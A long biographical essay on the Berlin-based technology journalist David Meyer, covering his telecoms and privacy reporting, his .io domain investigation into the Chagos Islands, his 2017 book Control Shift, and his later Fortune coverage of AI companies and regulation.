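# David Meyer: European technology journalist and former Fortune writer

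## Meyer's career before Fortune: ZDNet, GigaOm and Politico

David Meyer is a South African-born technology journalist who lives in Berlin and has covered European technology regulation for much of his career. He wrote Data Sheet, the weekday technology newsletter of the American business magazine Fortune, and *Control Shift* (2017), a book on digital rights, meaning established rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to digital technology. Fortune's author page lists him as a former writer on its Europe team, and his last article there is dated 28 March 2025.

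That last article was about the EU's new law on artificial intelligence, a subject he came to late. Before Fortune he wrote about phone networks, spyware, privacy law and Google's fights with regulators. The story his next employer boasted about was on the .io internet domain and the Chagos Islanders.

### From Cape Town to Berlin

The fullest account of Meyer's early life is in the notice Politico Europe, the European edition of the American political news outlet, used to announce new reporters on 15 April 2015. *Politico Europe hires economy, tech and media reporters* (Roush, 2015) reprints the text. According to the notice, Meyer took a dual degree in English and archaeology in Cape Town, worked as a medical secretary and a toy demonstrator, and hoped to become a rock star in London. According to Fortune, he also holds an M.A. from Bournemouth University and has lived in Europe since the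 late 1990s. Neither biography gives a year for either degree.

When music did not pay, he went into general news. According to his ZDNet biography, he worked behind the scenes for BBC radio and read the news on air for independent stations. He then covered British telecoms for six years at ZDNet, a technology news site. If he went straight from there to his next job in 2012, he started at ZDNet in about 2006. The undated biography describes him as a freelancer in Berlin, so he either left Britain while still covering telecoms or kept contributing to ZDNet afterwards.

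At ZDNet, Meyer covered fixed and wireless communications, internet technologies, mobile devices and regulation. Phone companies need spectrum and permissions from the state, and they often have to sell access to their networks on terms that a regulator sets, so telecoms reporters end up reading consultation papers even if they didn't plan to write about policy.

In 2012 Meyer became European technology correspondent for GigaOm, an American technology news site. By March 2015 GigaOm was in trouble, and a reader of one trade blog remarked that month that it was about to fold. On 13 March Fortune published his article *How Europe's new Web privacy complaint rules will hit Silicon Valley* (Meyer, 2015), about the EU's draft privacy law. Its tagline named no employer for him. He joined Politico as a European technology reporter, still in Berlin, in the week before the announcement of 15 April.

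None of the biographies gives a date for Meyer's departure from Politico. He was writing for Fortune again by the following spring. Meyer (2016) covered a British surveillance bill on 1 March, and *Google Needs to Give EU Better Data, Says Antitrust Chief* (Meyer, 2016) covered the Google case on 7 March. One Fortune article would be weak evidence that he had left Politico, since he had written for Fortune before he went there, but two in a week suggest that he had. That would mean he spent less than eleven months at Politico.

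### Privacy law, Google and spyware

Much of this reporting requires some knowledge of how the EU makes law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own version, then negotiate a common text and approve it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that governs what companies and public bodies may do with people's personal data, went through this process. The Commission proposed it in early 2012 to replace differing national rules. Parliament backed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, as the Benton Institute's *Web firms face a strict new set of privacy rules in Europe* summarised at the time. The governments took another year to settle their main dispute. Parliament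 and the Council adopted the final regulation on 27 April 2016, the date cited in the law article *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems*, and it has applied since May 2018.

Meyer's Fortune piece of March 2015 was about that quarrel over who should handle a complaint against a company that operates in many countries. Under the Commission's original plan, the regulator in the country of the company's European headquarters would take the lead. For Google and Facebook that meant Ireland, which had low taxes and a fairly small data protection authority. If regulators in other countries disagreed, a new European Data Protection Board could only give advice. Parliament and then the Council wanted people to be able to complain to the authority in their own country, and wanted the board to be able to make binding decisions. That would have given German regulators, who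 tended to be stricter than the Irish, real power over Google.

Meyer reported that the digital rights groups EDRi and Access, along with certain internet companies, preferred the Commission's version because they expected the new one to slow complaints and complicate matters for business. The Council's own lawyers had warned that making people pursue a complaint in another country was too inconvenient, and perhaps illegal. Steve Peers, a professor of EU law at the University of Essex, told Meyer that the original was simpler, but guessed that regulators sitting together on the board would mostly compromise before a formal dispute began.

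Meyer spends one paragraph on his own view, which is that both sides had a point. He thought that giving the lead to the headquarters country might tempt companies to settle wherever the regulator was small, but that a single regulator would be simpler. In fairness to the Irish, he added that their authority was starting to get more money. It is a careful article for a general business magazine, and most of it explains which body wants what, what still has to happen, and when a company would feel the effect.

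Google's competition case was the other big Brussels story of these years. In such cases the Commission investigates and charges companies itself, without a vote in Parliament. On 15 April 2015, after looking into Google for five years, it formally accused the company of abusing its dominance of online search and opened a second investigation into the Android operating system. Smith (2015), in *E.U. hits Google with antitrust double whammy*, thought it might become the biggest antitrust case of the internet age. Politico announced Meyer's hiring the same day and said he would follow Google's regulatory troubles closely, as he had at GigaOm. Almost a year later he was still covering the case, now for Fortune, and reported that Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, was unhappy with the information Google had supplied since she charged it.

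Meyer also often covered surveillance, as most technology reporters did after Edward Snowden leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. In February 2015 he reported for GigaOm on Gamma International, a British-German company that allegedly sold its FinFisher spyware to the government of Bahrain, which seems to have used it against activists. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware firm Gamma failed on human rights, says OECD* preserves the opening of the story. Privacy International, a campaign group, had successfully complained about Gamma under the corporate conduct guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Meyer described this as the first time the OECD had found a surveillance software company in violation of its human rights guidelines.

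The finding came from the OECD's "national contact point" in Britain, which the British government runs. Meyer credits the OECD itself in his headline and first sentence, though his third sentence names the national contact point as the office that took the complaint. *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation* (2015), from Citizen Lab, the Toronto group that studies spyware, used the same shorthand. Meyer also made his sympathies clear, calling Gamma "notorious" and Bahrain "a big-time human rights abuser".

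Meyer took a drier tone when writing about the British surveillance bill. An earlier draft had defined data as including "any information that is not data", and Meyer judged the government's new wording just as broad, if less paradoxical. He attributed the more serious criticism, that Britain would have one of the most draconian surveillance laws of any democracy, to Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group.

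### "The dark side of .io"

Meyer's best-known investigation from this period appeared on GigaOm on 30 June 2014. *About those .io domain names* (2014), a post on the trade blog Domain Name Wire, recorded the full headline that day, which was about Britain's profits from web addresses and the "shady Cold War land deal" behind them. The blog expected the story to surprise many start-ups, both because of the land deal and because few of them knew that .io stood for a place.

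A country-code domain is a two-letter ending on a web address that belongs to a particular country or territory, as .de belongs to Germany. Anyone who wants an address with that ending pays a registry, which keeps the master list of names. Some small places earn substantial income this way. Tuvalu, in the Pacific, gets almost a tenth of its annual revenue from .tv, according to the Lowy Institute's *Diego Garcia dispute hits cyberspace*. Technology companies like .io because programmers read it as "input/output", but the letters stand for the British Indian Ocean Territory, also known as the Chagos Islands.

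The islands had a settled population, mostly descended from enslaved Africans whom the French had brought to the then uninhabited islands in the 18th century. After abolition their descendants worked on the coconut plantations. In the 1960s the United States wanted a military base in the Indian Ocean and asked Britain for land without people on it. Britain separated the archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, shortly before Mauritius became independent, and leased the largest island, Diego Garcia, to the Americans. It bought the plantations and closed them, hoping the islanders would leave voluntarily. Many stayed, and by 1973 Britain had removed them all, telling the United Nations that they were only migrant workers. A British cable of 1966 had dismissed them as "some few Tarzans or Men Fridays", a phrase quoted by both Meyer and *io*, the artist James Bridle's 2015 essay for Citizen Ex. Estimates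 of their number run from about 1,500 to 2,000. Most ended up in Mauritius and the Seychelles, many of them in poverty, and they have fought in the courts ever since to go home. The islands are still British. *io safe for now as Trump puts Chagos deal on ice* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the UK government froze its plan to hand them to Mauritius, for lack of American support.

Meyer's contribution was to ask who got the money. The registry was a small British company, Internet Computer Bureau (ICB), which had held .io since 1997. A name cost about £60 a year, or twice that for a buyer outside the EU. ICB's head, Paul Kane, told Meyer that the company could go on running .io "more or less indefinitely, unless we make a technical mistake". He would not say how many names it sold or how much the state received, but he said a fixed amount per name went to what he called the "Crown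 bank" and the rest went into internet infrastructure. He also said that the authorities received the profits "to operate services as they see fit", and that each overseas territory had an account for the purpose.

Based on this, Meyer wrote that the profits from every .io name flowed to the government that had expelled the islanders, and added his own view that the islanders should arguably be getting the money instead. He had asked the Foreign Office how much it received, but it had not answered by the time the article came out. Representatives of the Chagossians told him they had not known that anyone was selling the names. Other outlets picked up the story, including The Independent, where a Chagossian leader, Allen Vincatassin, called on the government to disclose the income. The Goldstein Report's *British Government Continues Appalling Treatment Of Chagos Islands, Taking .IO Profits*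 relayed both versions to the domain trade without questioning them.

The government denied taking any share of .io sales, according to a reader commenting below Domain Incite's March 2015 report, *Start-ups protest “the dark side of .io”*. The reader linked to two written answers in Parliament, dated 10 July and 26 September 2014. Citizen Ex quotes government answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests, which said there was "no agreement between the UK Government and ICB" on running the domain. Kane himself then appeared to back away. Another comment below the Domain Incite report relays his reply to a direct question in March 2015: "We do not pay a per-name fee to the UK government". When Bridle approached him for the essay, he answered that he was "a techie" and wished to stay out of the matter.

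Kane's two accounts contradict each other, because a fixed amount per name is a per-name fee. Either the arrangement changed within nine months or he described it wrongly once. His later denial is also narrower than the government's, since he denied only a per-name fee, which doesn't rule out a lump sum or a share of the profits. One possible explanation for the contradiction is that in 2014 he was talking about ICB's domains in general. The company also ran .ac for Ascension Island and .sh for Saint Helena, which, unlike the Chagos Islands, have civilian communities with services to pay for. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have asked him about it.

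Information that later became public about the company favours the government. Murphy, who writes Domain Incite, reported in November 2023 that the state received only ordinary corporation tax, which for ICB was about £26,000 in 2021 on a turnover of £16.4 million. The domain company Afilias bought ICB for $70 million in 2017, when .io had some 270,000 names, and by 2023 turnover had reached £29.6 million. A group of Chagossian refugees filed a complaint against the new owners with the OECD's contact point in Ireland, using the same procedure that had been used successfully against Gamma. In 2023 the contact point recommended that companies in this position should be able to show they had checked for human rights problems.

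So the headline was probably wrong about who profited. Meyer quoted Kane at length, and Kane was the one man who ought to have known. But Kane was the only source, the Foreign Office had yet to reply, and the headline presented as fact a claim that the article could only attribute to him. What mattered most to the islanders was that they received none of the money, whether it went to the Treasury or to a company in Bournemouth. Neither Kane nor the government claimed otherwise.

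The article also led to a charity campaign. Meyer had asked several founders of .io start-ups how they felt about the name. One was shocked and said he would think twice before buying another .io domain. Oliver Gajek, who ran an email security company, suggested that somebody should get .io owners to donate to a relevant charity. Ben Verbeken, of the ticketing start-up Seats.io, said that to his company .io meant input and output and was not a geographical indication. But nine months later Verbeken launched almost exactly the campaign that Gajek had described. With BigBoards.io, he set up a site at thedarksideof.io, an address that echoes Meyer's headline, where firms could pledge to match the cost of their domain with a gift to a Chagossian group. He told Domain Incite that changing the company's name would only have been running away from the problem.

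The pledges, about $100 for the first year of a name and $50 a year after that, were too small to rival Tuvalu's income. The Lowy Institute later said the site had succeeded in getting start-ups to donate, but gave no figure.

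## Control Shift, his 2017 book on technology and rights

Up to 2016, Meyer had mostly covered privacy law, spyware and Google in separate news stories. He tried to connect these subjects in *Control Shift* (Meyer, 2017), which he wrote in non-technical language for general readers. The book, subtitled *How Technology Affects You and Your Rights*, came out in paperback on 26 November 2017 and has 256 pages. Booksellers list it as independently published.

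According to its description, *Control Shift* argues that technology is shifting the balance of people's lives, "for better and for worse". People must urgently decide how to make it work for them and not for "those who want to wield power over us", the description says, and if they don't take stock, they will soon be unable to protect the human rights they have won. The title, also the names of two keyboard keys, refers to this shift in control.

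The book's deadline is more contentious than its claim that technology shifts power. Parliaments can repeal bad laws, and the EU had just replaced its 1995 privacy law with the tougher GDPR, so it isn't obvious why rights would ever be past saving. The description gives no reason. Meyer came across a possible one a few months later, while reporting *How one European smart city is giving power back to its citizens*, an ITPro article on Barcelona. An adviser to several cities told him that some councils had signed long contracts with technology suppliers, which left their successors having to buy data about their own cities from those suppliers. An election doesn't cancel such a contract, but a council can wait for it to expire or pay to leave. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than the book's, that delay makes control expensive to recover.

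### How the book uses rights

The fullest account of the book's contents is *Book Review*, published on 3 January 2018 by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers. According to the reviewer, Meyer considers how technological changes affect fundamental rights, mainly privacy, but also with much attention to freedom of expression and respect for property.

The reviewer liked, for example, how Meyer handled false news alongside free speech and the "liability shield", the rule that protects platforms such as Facebook from legal responsibility for what their users post. In the EU, platforms keep that protection only if they act once they know a post is illegal.

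Much false news is legal, however. A government can ban it, but then officials have to decide what is true. It can instead make platforms liable, but then they have to judge an enormous number of posts. A platform risks a penalty for every bad post it leaves up and loses almost nothing by deleting a good one, so it will delete when in doubt, and people will lose lawful speech without any court having ruled against them. If the government keeps platforms shielded from liability, those people can go on speaking, but so can the people spreading false stories.

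The reviewer writes of "the importance of intermediary liability shields", which suggests that Meyer wanted to keep them, though this may be the reviewer's own opinion. Support for the shields would fit an article Meyer wrote in February 2016 for IT Pro, a British business technology site. According to IT Pro's list of his articles, that piece was about how marginalised groups "find a lot to love about Twitter's raw nature".

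The reviewer also praised the contrast between commercial and government surveillance. A government can compel people, while a company usually has to get them to sign up, but governments can also demand data that companies have already collected. Meyer had reported on both kinds, covering the British surveillance bill and the rules for Google and Facebook. Another section compares how countries argued over net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike. His years covering telecoms must have helped him there.

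Artificial intelligence appears once in the book's description, in a list that runs from "media upheavals and mass surveillance" to "the future of our nations". SCL's reviewer doesn't mention it, and refers readers to Amazon for the chapter titles instead of listing them. So Meyer counted AI among the problems for human rights in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, but neither the description nor the review shows what he thought the problem was or how many pages he gave it. Control was still one of his themes in 2026, when he was presenting *Tech Gets Real*, a podcast about "staying in control", by then mainly with AI in mind.

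### The lack of detail

SCL's reviewer called the book a "superb encapsulation" of nearly every important technology issue of the previous couple of years, and compared reading it to a tour with a knowledgeable guide. The reviewer, who already followed the field closely, thought similar readers would find it a useful reminder of how much had happened and newcomers would find it an excellent introduction. The review contains no real criticism. The reviewer likened the book to a restaurant's tasting menu because Meyer examines no single topic in great detail, but considered this a strength, since plenty of "weighty tomes" already cover each issue.

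That defence works for a technology lawyer, who can read the weightier books. Meyer was writing for people who probably never will, so they are unlikely to find what he leaves out elsewhere.

Meyer closes with steps that companies and individuals can take. The reviewer thought some were practical and others "a little more hopeful". How much detail readers need depends on what they want to do next. Simple advice, such as switching to an encrypted messaging app, needs only a paragraph. Someone who wants a company to delete their data needs to know when the law gives them that right, who holds the data, and where to complain if the company refuses. A company trying to comply needs much more detail.

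Breadth does help readers see how fixing one problem can worsen another. Someone who has read only about false news might campaign to abolish the liability shield without noticing what that would do to lawful speech. So the reviewer's argument holds for readers who are still working out which problems matter and how the remedies conflict, but it is much weaker for those who have picked a problem and want to act on it.

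The proposals also don't seem to fit the thesis. The description addresses "societies and citizens", and most of Meyer's earlier reporting was about what lawmakers and regulators should do, but the reviewer mentions steps only for companies and individuals. The review may leave out what Meyer asked of governments. If he asked nothing of them, his proposals are inadequate for the problem he describes.

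### Connected Rights and the privacy press

Meyer was also writing a weekly newsletter, which a biography printed by And Leuven, a 2018 conference, calls Connected Rights. The newsletter seems to have helped sell the book. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in January 2018 that it was one of the very few newsletters they actually read, and that they had bought the book mostly to show support. They particularly liked the European case studies, which they said most books in the field lack, but found the book "a bit dry" at times, whereas SCL's reviewer thought it easy to read. Only three people had rated the book on the surviving copy of the Goodreads page, so its readership may have been small.

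He went into far more detail in *Blockchain technology is on a collision course with EU privacy law*, an early 2018 article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body for people who handle data protection. It covers one narrow conflict between blockchains and the GDPR, which was about to take effect. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions held on many computers, and people trust it because in practice nobody can alter past entries. But the GDPR lets people, in many circumstances, demand that an organisation correct or delete their personal data. Fines run up to €20 million or 4 percent of global revenue.

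Meyer distinguishes private blockchains, which a limited group controls, from public ones such as Bitcoin's, which nobody really controls. Changing an old entry requires most of the computers in the network to agree on a new version of the record and continue from it. A private group can do this fairly easily, but it is extremely rare on a public blockchain.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Greg McMullen, a lawyer who co-founded a blockchain database project in Berlin, told Meyer that the law assumes a company can use contracts to pass its duties on to whoever hosts its data. But nobody can sign a contract with every computer on a public network. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament who had steered the GDPR through, answered that on public blockchains each user who enters personal data is responsible for complying, and in most cases won't.

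McMullen suggested putting only a "hash" of the data on the blockchain. A hash is a code computed from the data, and if the system works properly, nobody can turn it back into the data. Someone who has the original can check it against the hash. If a person asks for deletion, the company deletes the original and leaves the blockchain unchanged. McMullen thought this might satisfy the law, and Meyer reports it as a possibility.

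Meyer mostly let his sources argue among themselves, but he questioned one prediction. Jutta Steiner, the founder of a blockchain start-up, expected regulators to adjust the GDPR so that Europe would not fall behind. Meyer wrote that this seemed unlikely any time soon, since EU laws tend to last and the GDPR's predecessor dated from 1995. Three of his four sources worked on blockchain projects, and the fourth had helped make the GDPR. He quoted no data protection authority, although those authorities would decide whom to fine.

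Meyer's article (2018) also ran in *PinG*, a German privacy journal, on 11 May. The reprint kept the phrase "in a few months' time" for the GDPR's arrival, which was then two weeks away. An article in the European Review of Private Law, *Blockchain & data protection…and why they are not on a collision course* (2018), took the opposite position in its title. The two articles may disagree less than their titles suggest. The law article notes that developers created certain permissioned, or private, blockchains in response to the shortcomings of public ones, and Meyer had already said that private blockchains were easier to change.

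He gave location tracking similar treatment in *What the GDPR will mean for companies tracking location*, published by the IAPP. Shops and advertisers were increasingly using people's location to count visitors or send them offers. Location counts as personal data whenever it relates to an identifiable person, so these companies faced new duties, starting with formal privacy risk assessments. One lawyer, Coraggio, told Meyer that a further Commission proposal could bring a "revolution" for the business and widen the gap between the EU and the rest of the world. Coraggio also thought that companies that adapted early would gain an advantage, because their customers would no longer accept technology that might get them fined. This advice is useful to companies but offers little to the people whose phones are tracked.

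### Barcelona and the control of city data

The IT Pro feature of 14 February 2018 is closer in spirit to the book. Meyer asks who decides which of a city's problems deserve sensors and software, and who owns the resulting data. Francesca Bria, Barcelona's digital chief, told him that cities had bought technology from large suppliers before asking what it was for. Barcelona had separate sensor networks for lighting, pavements and water quality, which could not exchange data in a standard way, and the city couldn't access the data.

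Bria wanted open-source systems, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and she wanted citizens to decide what data to share and with whom. Barcelona had joined Decode, a project with €5 million from the European Commission, to try this out. Someone with a noise sensor at home, for example, might share its readings only with the council. ITPro reported that residents in Bristol had helped design frog-shaped sensors that measured damp in their homes, and that the data went to the council to help it tackle the problem.

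Meyer concludes that there is "every reason to hope" that citizens will increasingly control such technology and its data. His evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Decode was still preparing its pilots, and the Bristol project was a small community scheme with several backers, including the council. Bria was defending her own policy, Mara Balestrini's consultancy had advised both cities, and the third person he quotes ran the organisation behind the frogs. He names IBM and Cisco as the companies that had pushed the older approach but quotes neither.

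He also reports that Decode was considering using blockchain and encryption to protect people's privacy. He doesn't mention in the feature that blockchain can conflict with the right to deletion, although he explained this conflict to the IAPP's readers at about the same time. Decode may have had a solution, since a blockchain that records only who may see the data raises fewer problems than one that stores the data.

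### The consultancy

Leuven's biography of Meyer calls him "a journalist and privacy consultant". Nothing else seems to be known about his consulting work. His IAPP contributor page calls him a technology writer, and Fortune's biography, which describes *Control Shift* as a "digital rights primer", doesn't mention consulting either.

It matters because the GDPR was creating a lot of paid work in 2018 for people who could explain it. A consultant who helps companies comply benefits when the law looks difficult and the fines look frightening, while one who advises a company inconvenienced by the law may benefit when it looks unreasonable. A journalist with either kind of client could favor that client's interests without meaning to, and an article on fines of up to €20 million also promotes compliance advice in a small way.

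There is no evidence that this happened. Meyer presents both sides in his blockchain article, giving Albrecht's warning and the start-ups' complaints at length. A second job is not unusual for a freelancer, and advising companies may have taught him how they deal with the rules in practice. But readers could judge the effect of this work on his reporting only if they knew who his clients were, or at least that none had a stake in the story. Neither the blockchain article nor the Barcelona feature mentions any consulting work.

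## Fortune and the Data Sheet newsletter: how AI became his main subject

Meyer had been writing for Fortune, on and off, for more than two years when *Control Shift* came out. His first known article there, on privacy complaints, appeared in March 2015, and he began writing for the magazine steadily the following winter. Fortune's *Privacy*, an index of the magazine's articles on that subject, lists six pieces by him between 18 January and 3 February 2016. Three were about whether companies could keep sending Europeans' data to the United States. Given these dates, he probably spent no more than about nine months at Politico.

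His author archive doesn't show when he joined the staff, because Fortune displays only 100 pages of it, with 15 items on each, and the oldest item is from 12 November 2019. Those 1,500 items were published in under five and a half years, a rate of more than one per working day. Many were newsletters that he co-signed with Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive. The rest covered whatever was happening in Europe. In one week of November 2019 he wrote about Airbus's troubled military transport plane, Israeli wine labels and a British election promise of free broadband. In the weeks around New Year 2021, five of the 15 headlines Fortune lists for him were about COVID vaccines. He was working as a general business reporter, and technology was one of his subjects.

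### Data Sheet

That changed in February 2023, when he took over much of Data Sheet. Fortune had launched the newsletter in August 2014 as a daily email on business technology, with Heather Clancy as its first writer. Nusca (2014) explained in *Sign up for Data Sheet, Fortune’s new business technology newsletter* that the name comes from the documents that set out a product's basic characteristics. By 2020 the newsletter had roughly the form it kept under Meyer: a short signed essay, summaries of the day's news, mostly from other outlets, then links to Fortune articles and a lighter item to finish.

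Several journalists wrote Data Sheet in turn. Adam Lashinsky stopped writing it when he left Fortune in October 2020, and told readers to wait and see who came next. Jacob Carpenter wrote it for 15 months, until 2 February 2023. Carpenter (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Wall Street are finally meeting in the middle*, wished he had been "on the generative A.I. train earlier". He handed over to a "rotating cast" led by Meyer, Andrea Guzman, Kylie Robison and Alexandra Sternlicht.

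Meyer wrote most issues of the newsletter. Fortune lists one under his name alone for every Monday to Thursday from 7 to 16 February, and he kept almost the same schedule in September 2023 and July 2024. Guzman compiled the news summaries, at least at first.

Two weeks into the job, Meyer warned of "a new era of Big Tech recklessness" in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things* (Meyer, 2023), an essay mostly about Twitter and Meta. Elon Musk had laid off much of Twitter's staff, and Meyer thought this had made hate speech rise sharply. Both companies had also started charging for verified accounts, which he thought would make poorer users "second-class citizens". The essay turns to chatbots at the end. Microsoft had released a version of its Bing search engine that compared users to Hitler and told them to leave their wives, and Google had rushed out a demonstration in which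 its chatbot Bard got facts wrong.

Meyer was more forgiving of the chatbots than of the paid accounts. He thought the damage from chatbots could be undone and was perhaps to be expected, because they had to deal with real people to improve, which would be "messy and at times dangerous". Meyer, who had written a book on digital rights, was more worried at this stage about who could afford a verified account. He was also too pessimistic about Meta. He saw a "non-negligible chance" that it would soon have to pull Facebook and Instagram out of the EU, which never happened.

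### Counting the headlines

The archive shows how his beat changed. The table covers 11 of its pages and counts a headline as being about AI if it names AI, an AI company or an AI product. The last column gives the number of items Fortune files under newsletters.

| Dates of the 15 items | About AI | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| 12–19 November 2019 | 1 | 5 |
| 2–18 February 2020 | 0 | 11 |
| 15 December 2020–8 January 2021 | 0 | 8 |
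| 8–21 September 2021 | 0 | 9 |
| 7–17 February 2023 | 0 | 15 |
| 21 February–15 March 2023 | 4 | 14 |
| 30 August–26 September 2023 | 7 | 15 |
| 27 June–22 July 2024 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 November 2024–13 January 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| 14 January–12 February 2025 | 12 | 1 |
| 13 February–28 March 2025 | 12 | 0 |

Meyer wrote almost nothing about AI before 2023. The only early article that counts is a conference report on whether jobs at UPS would survive it. His February 2020 Fortune article on facial recognition in Berlin and London would also count under a looser definition, but nothing he wrote for Fortune in September 2021 comes close. He wrote nothing about AI in his first fortnight on Data Sheet either. On 7 February 2023, the day Microsoft announced that it was adding ChatGPT to Bing, his essay was about Meta's struggling metaverse.

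The count then rises twice, probably for different reasons. During 2023 it goes from none to seven while his job stays the same, so he must have been responding to the news or to his readers' interest in it. The second rise, around the turn of 2025, comes just as he stops writing newsletters. From late January 2025 nearly everything he published was a news report, and an editor can keep a news reporter on one subject, whereas a daily technology essayist has to cover many.

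Fifteen headlines is a small sample. If someone randomly split the 30 headlines from summer 2024 and from February and March 2025 into two groups of 15, the AI headlines would divide at least as unevenly as seven and 12 about one time in eight. Pooling the pages gives stronger evidence. The three pages from September 2023 to mid-January 2025 have 22 AI headlines out of 45, and the last two have 24 out of 30. A random split would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred.

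Even that is a little too certain, because news comes in bursts. Five of the 12 AI headlines that Fortune lists for January and February 2025 name DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had just alarmed American investors. Counting headlines is also a crude method, because it leaves out the essay on recklessness, which discusses chatbots, but includes a report on AMD's falling share price. Only about ten of the 24 AI headlines from 2025 are about government action, and most of the others are about companies, chips and new models. It is safe to conclude that AI went from a rare subject to roughly half his output in 2023, and to most of it by 2025. Policy was a large part of his AI coverage, though probably less than half.

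### OpenAI's board and its partners

The newsletter essays are the best place to find Meyer's own opinions about AI companies. He repeatedly wrote about OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its biggest investor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Meyer (2023) gave his verdict in the headline *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. A week later he was less sure the matter was closed. The Information and Reuters had reported that OpenAI's enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors, and in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, Meyer (2023) thought competitors would benefit from the uncertainty.

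Microsoft got a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple would get one too, as part of a deal to build ChatGPT into its devices. In *OpenAI’s reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings*, Meyer (2024) wrote that even by the "excessively cozy" standards of American AI this might be "too close for comfort". Apple and Microsoft are old rivals, and both would be using OpenAI's models in competing products, so their observers would often have to leave the room.

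He also concluded that Microsoft and OpenAI were both hedging their bets. Microsoft had taken key staff from the start-up Inflection and was reportedly building a rival model, while OpenAI was reportedly earning more than Microsoft from selling access to OpenAI's models. Apple seemed to be hedging less than he had thought, and looked set to favour OpenAI "for a long while yet". The facts in this essay come almost entirely from other outlets. Meyer asked all three companies for comment, but none had replied.

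Within a week, Microsoft gave up its observer seat, Apple decided not to take one, and OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing*, called this "a far more sensible approach." He argued that it was a bad time for the companies to look close. European officials had dropped one inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, but a broader European review of AI partnerships was under way, and British and American regulators were also watching. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, also linked the decision to the regulators. Microsoft said it gave up the seat because it now had confidence in the new board.

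The other reason came from a reader, a retired chair of a listed company, who doubted that directors could speak candidly with large customers listening. Meyer added that having two competing customers in the room would make candour even harder. The point about candour is good, and would hold even if no regulator were interested. The antitrust point is weaker because it concerns appearances. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and giving up a non-voting seat did little to reduce the influence that came with that investment.

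Meyer also left out the best argument for board observers, though he had supplied it himself a week earlier. Microsoft wanted the seat because Altman's dismissal had taken it by surprise. Scheduled meetings with management give a partner little protection against another surprise from the board, because management chooses what to share. Meyer also didn't revisit his prediction about Apple, though that prediction had lost its main support.

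### Privacy law reaches the chatbots

His old speciality turned out to be useful. Fortune published his essay "Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly" on 15 March 2023. Fifteen days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted OpenAI's use of personal data under the GDPR, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT until 28 April. OpenAI got the service restored by starting to make changes the Garante had ordered, such as a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to its use of their data. The restriction came sooner than his headline suggested, but the headline better fits the full investigation, which lasted until the Garante reached a decision on 2 November 2024.

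Before the Garante announced that decision, Meyer reported on 18 December 2024 that regulators had new guidelines for judging whether AI companies were breaking the GDPR (Meyer, 2024, *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*). The guidelines came from the European Data Protection Board, whose powers governments were still arguing over when he first wrote for Fortune.

The main legal question was whether a company needs people's consent before it trains a model on their data. The GDPR also allows organisations to rely on "legitimate interest", provided that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the reasons for using their data. The board accepted that AI companies could use this ground for training and deploying models if they had suitable safeguards. It gave examples of safeguards but declined to prescribe any, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU privacy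 regulators confirm that legitimate interest is a valid legal basis* (2024). The opinion also covered when a model counts as anonymous and what may happen to companies that use a model somebody else built unlawfully.

Meyer's headline, on what AI companies "must do" to avoid big fines, is therefore firmer than the guidance. Companies can learn from the opinion which arguments are open to them, but they would still have to persuade a regulator that their safeguards were good enough.

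On 20 December, two days after Meyer's report and almost 21 months after the Italian restriction, the Garante published its decision to fine OpenAI. According to Data Protection Report's *The EDPB opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025), the Garante alleged breaches of many GDPR articles, including those on having a legal basis for using data and on telling people about that use.

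### From essays to news reports

The headlines on Meyer's articles became less opinionated after the newsletters stopped. In September 2023 Fortune was publishing essays with titles like "Apple's AI-voidance is very Apple—and probably the right strategy". By early 2025 the headlines reported other people's judgments: critics seize on a scandal, safety advocates "slam" a government, researchers warn. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Meyer's, but the change fits the move from commentary to reporting. It also makes his opinions harder to find in the period when he was writing most about AI.

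His last newsletter item, on 21 January 2025, was already about AI. It covered a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its headline quoted OpenAI's critics calling the company's conduct "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the problems before it announced a record score. The public learned of OpenAI's role only when the score came out.

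In two February reports on official bodies that test AI for dangers, Meyer noticed early that the British and American governments were backing away from the word "safety". On 13 February he covered Britain's decision to drop its "AI safety focus", rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and sign up Anthropic, an American AI company, to help with public services. The institute has continued to study advanced models under the new name, so "drops" was too strong if readers took it to mean that the work would end. A week later he covered safety advocates' anger at the Trump administration's reported plans for the US standards agency, which housed the American equivalent. That body also survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its name.

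In March he turned to what AI companies wanted from Washington. On the 13th, Fortune published his report that OpenAI was citing competition with China as a reason to free it from copyright rules and state AI bills. Four days later he compared the American companies' proposals and found "very different ideas" about regulation and how to beat China. The industry suffered a setback on state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

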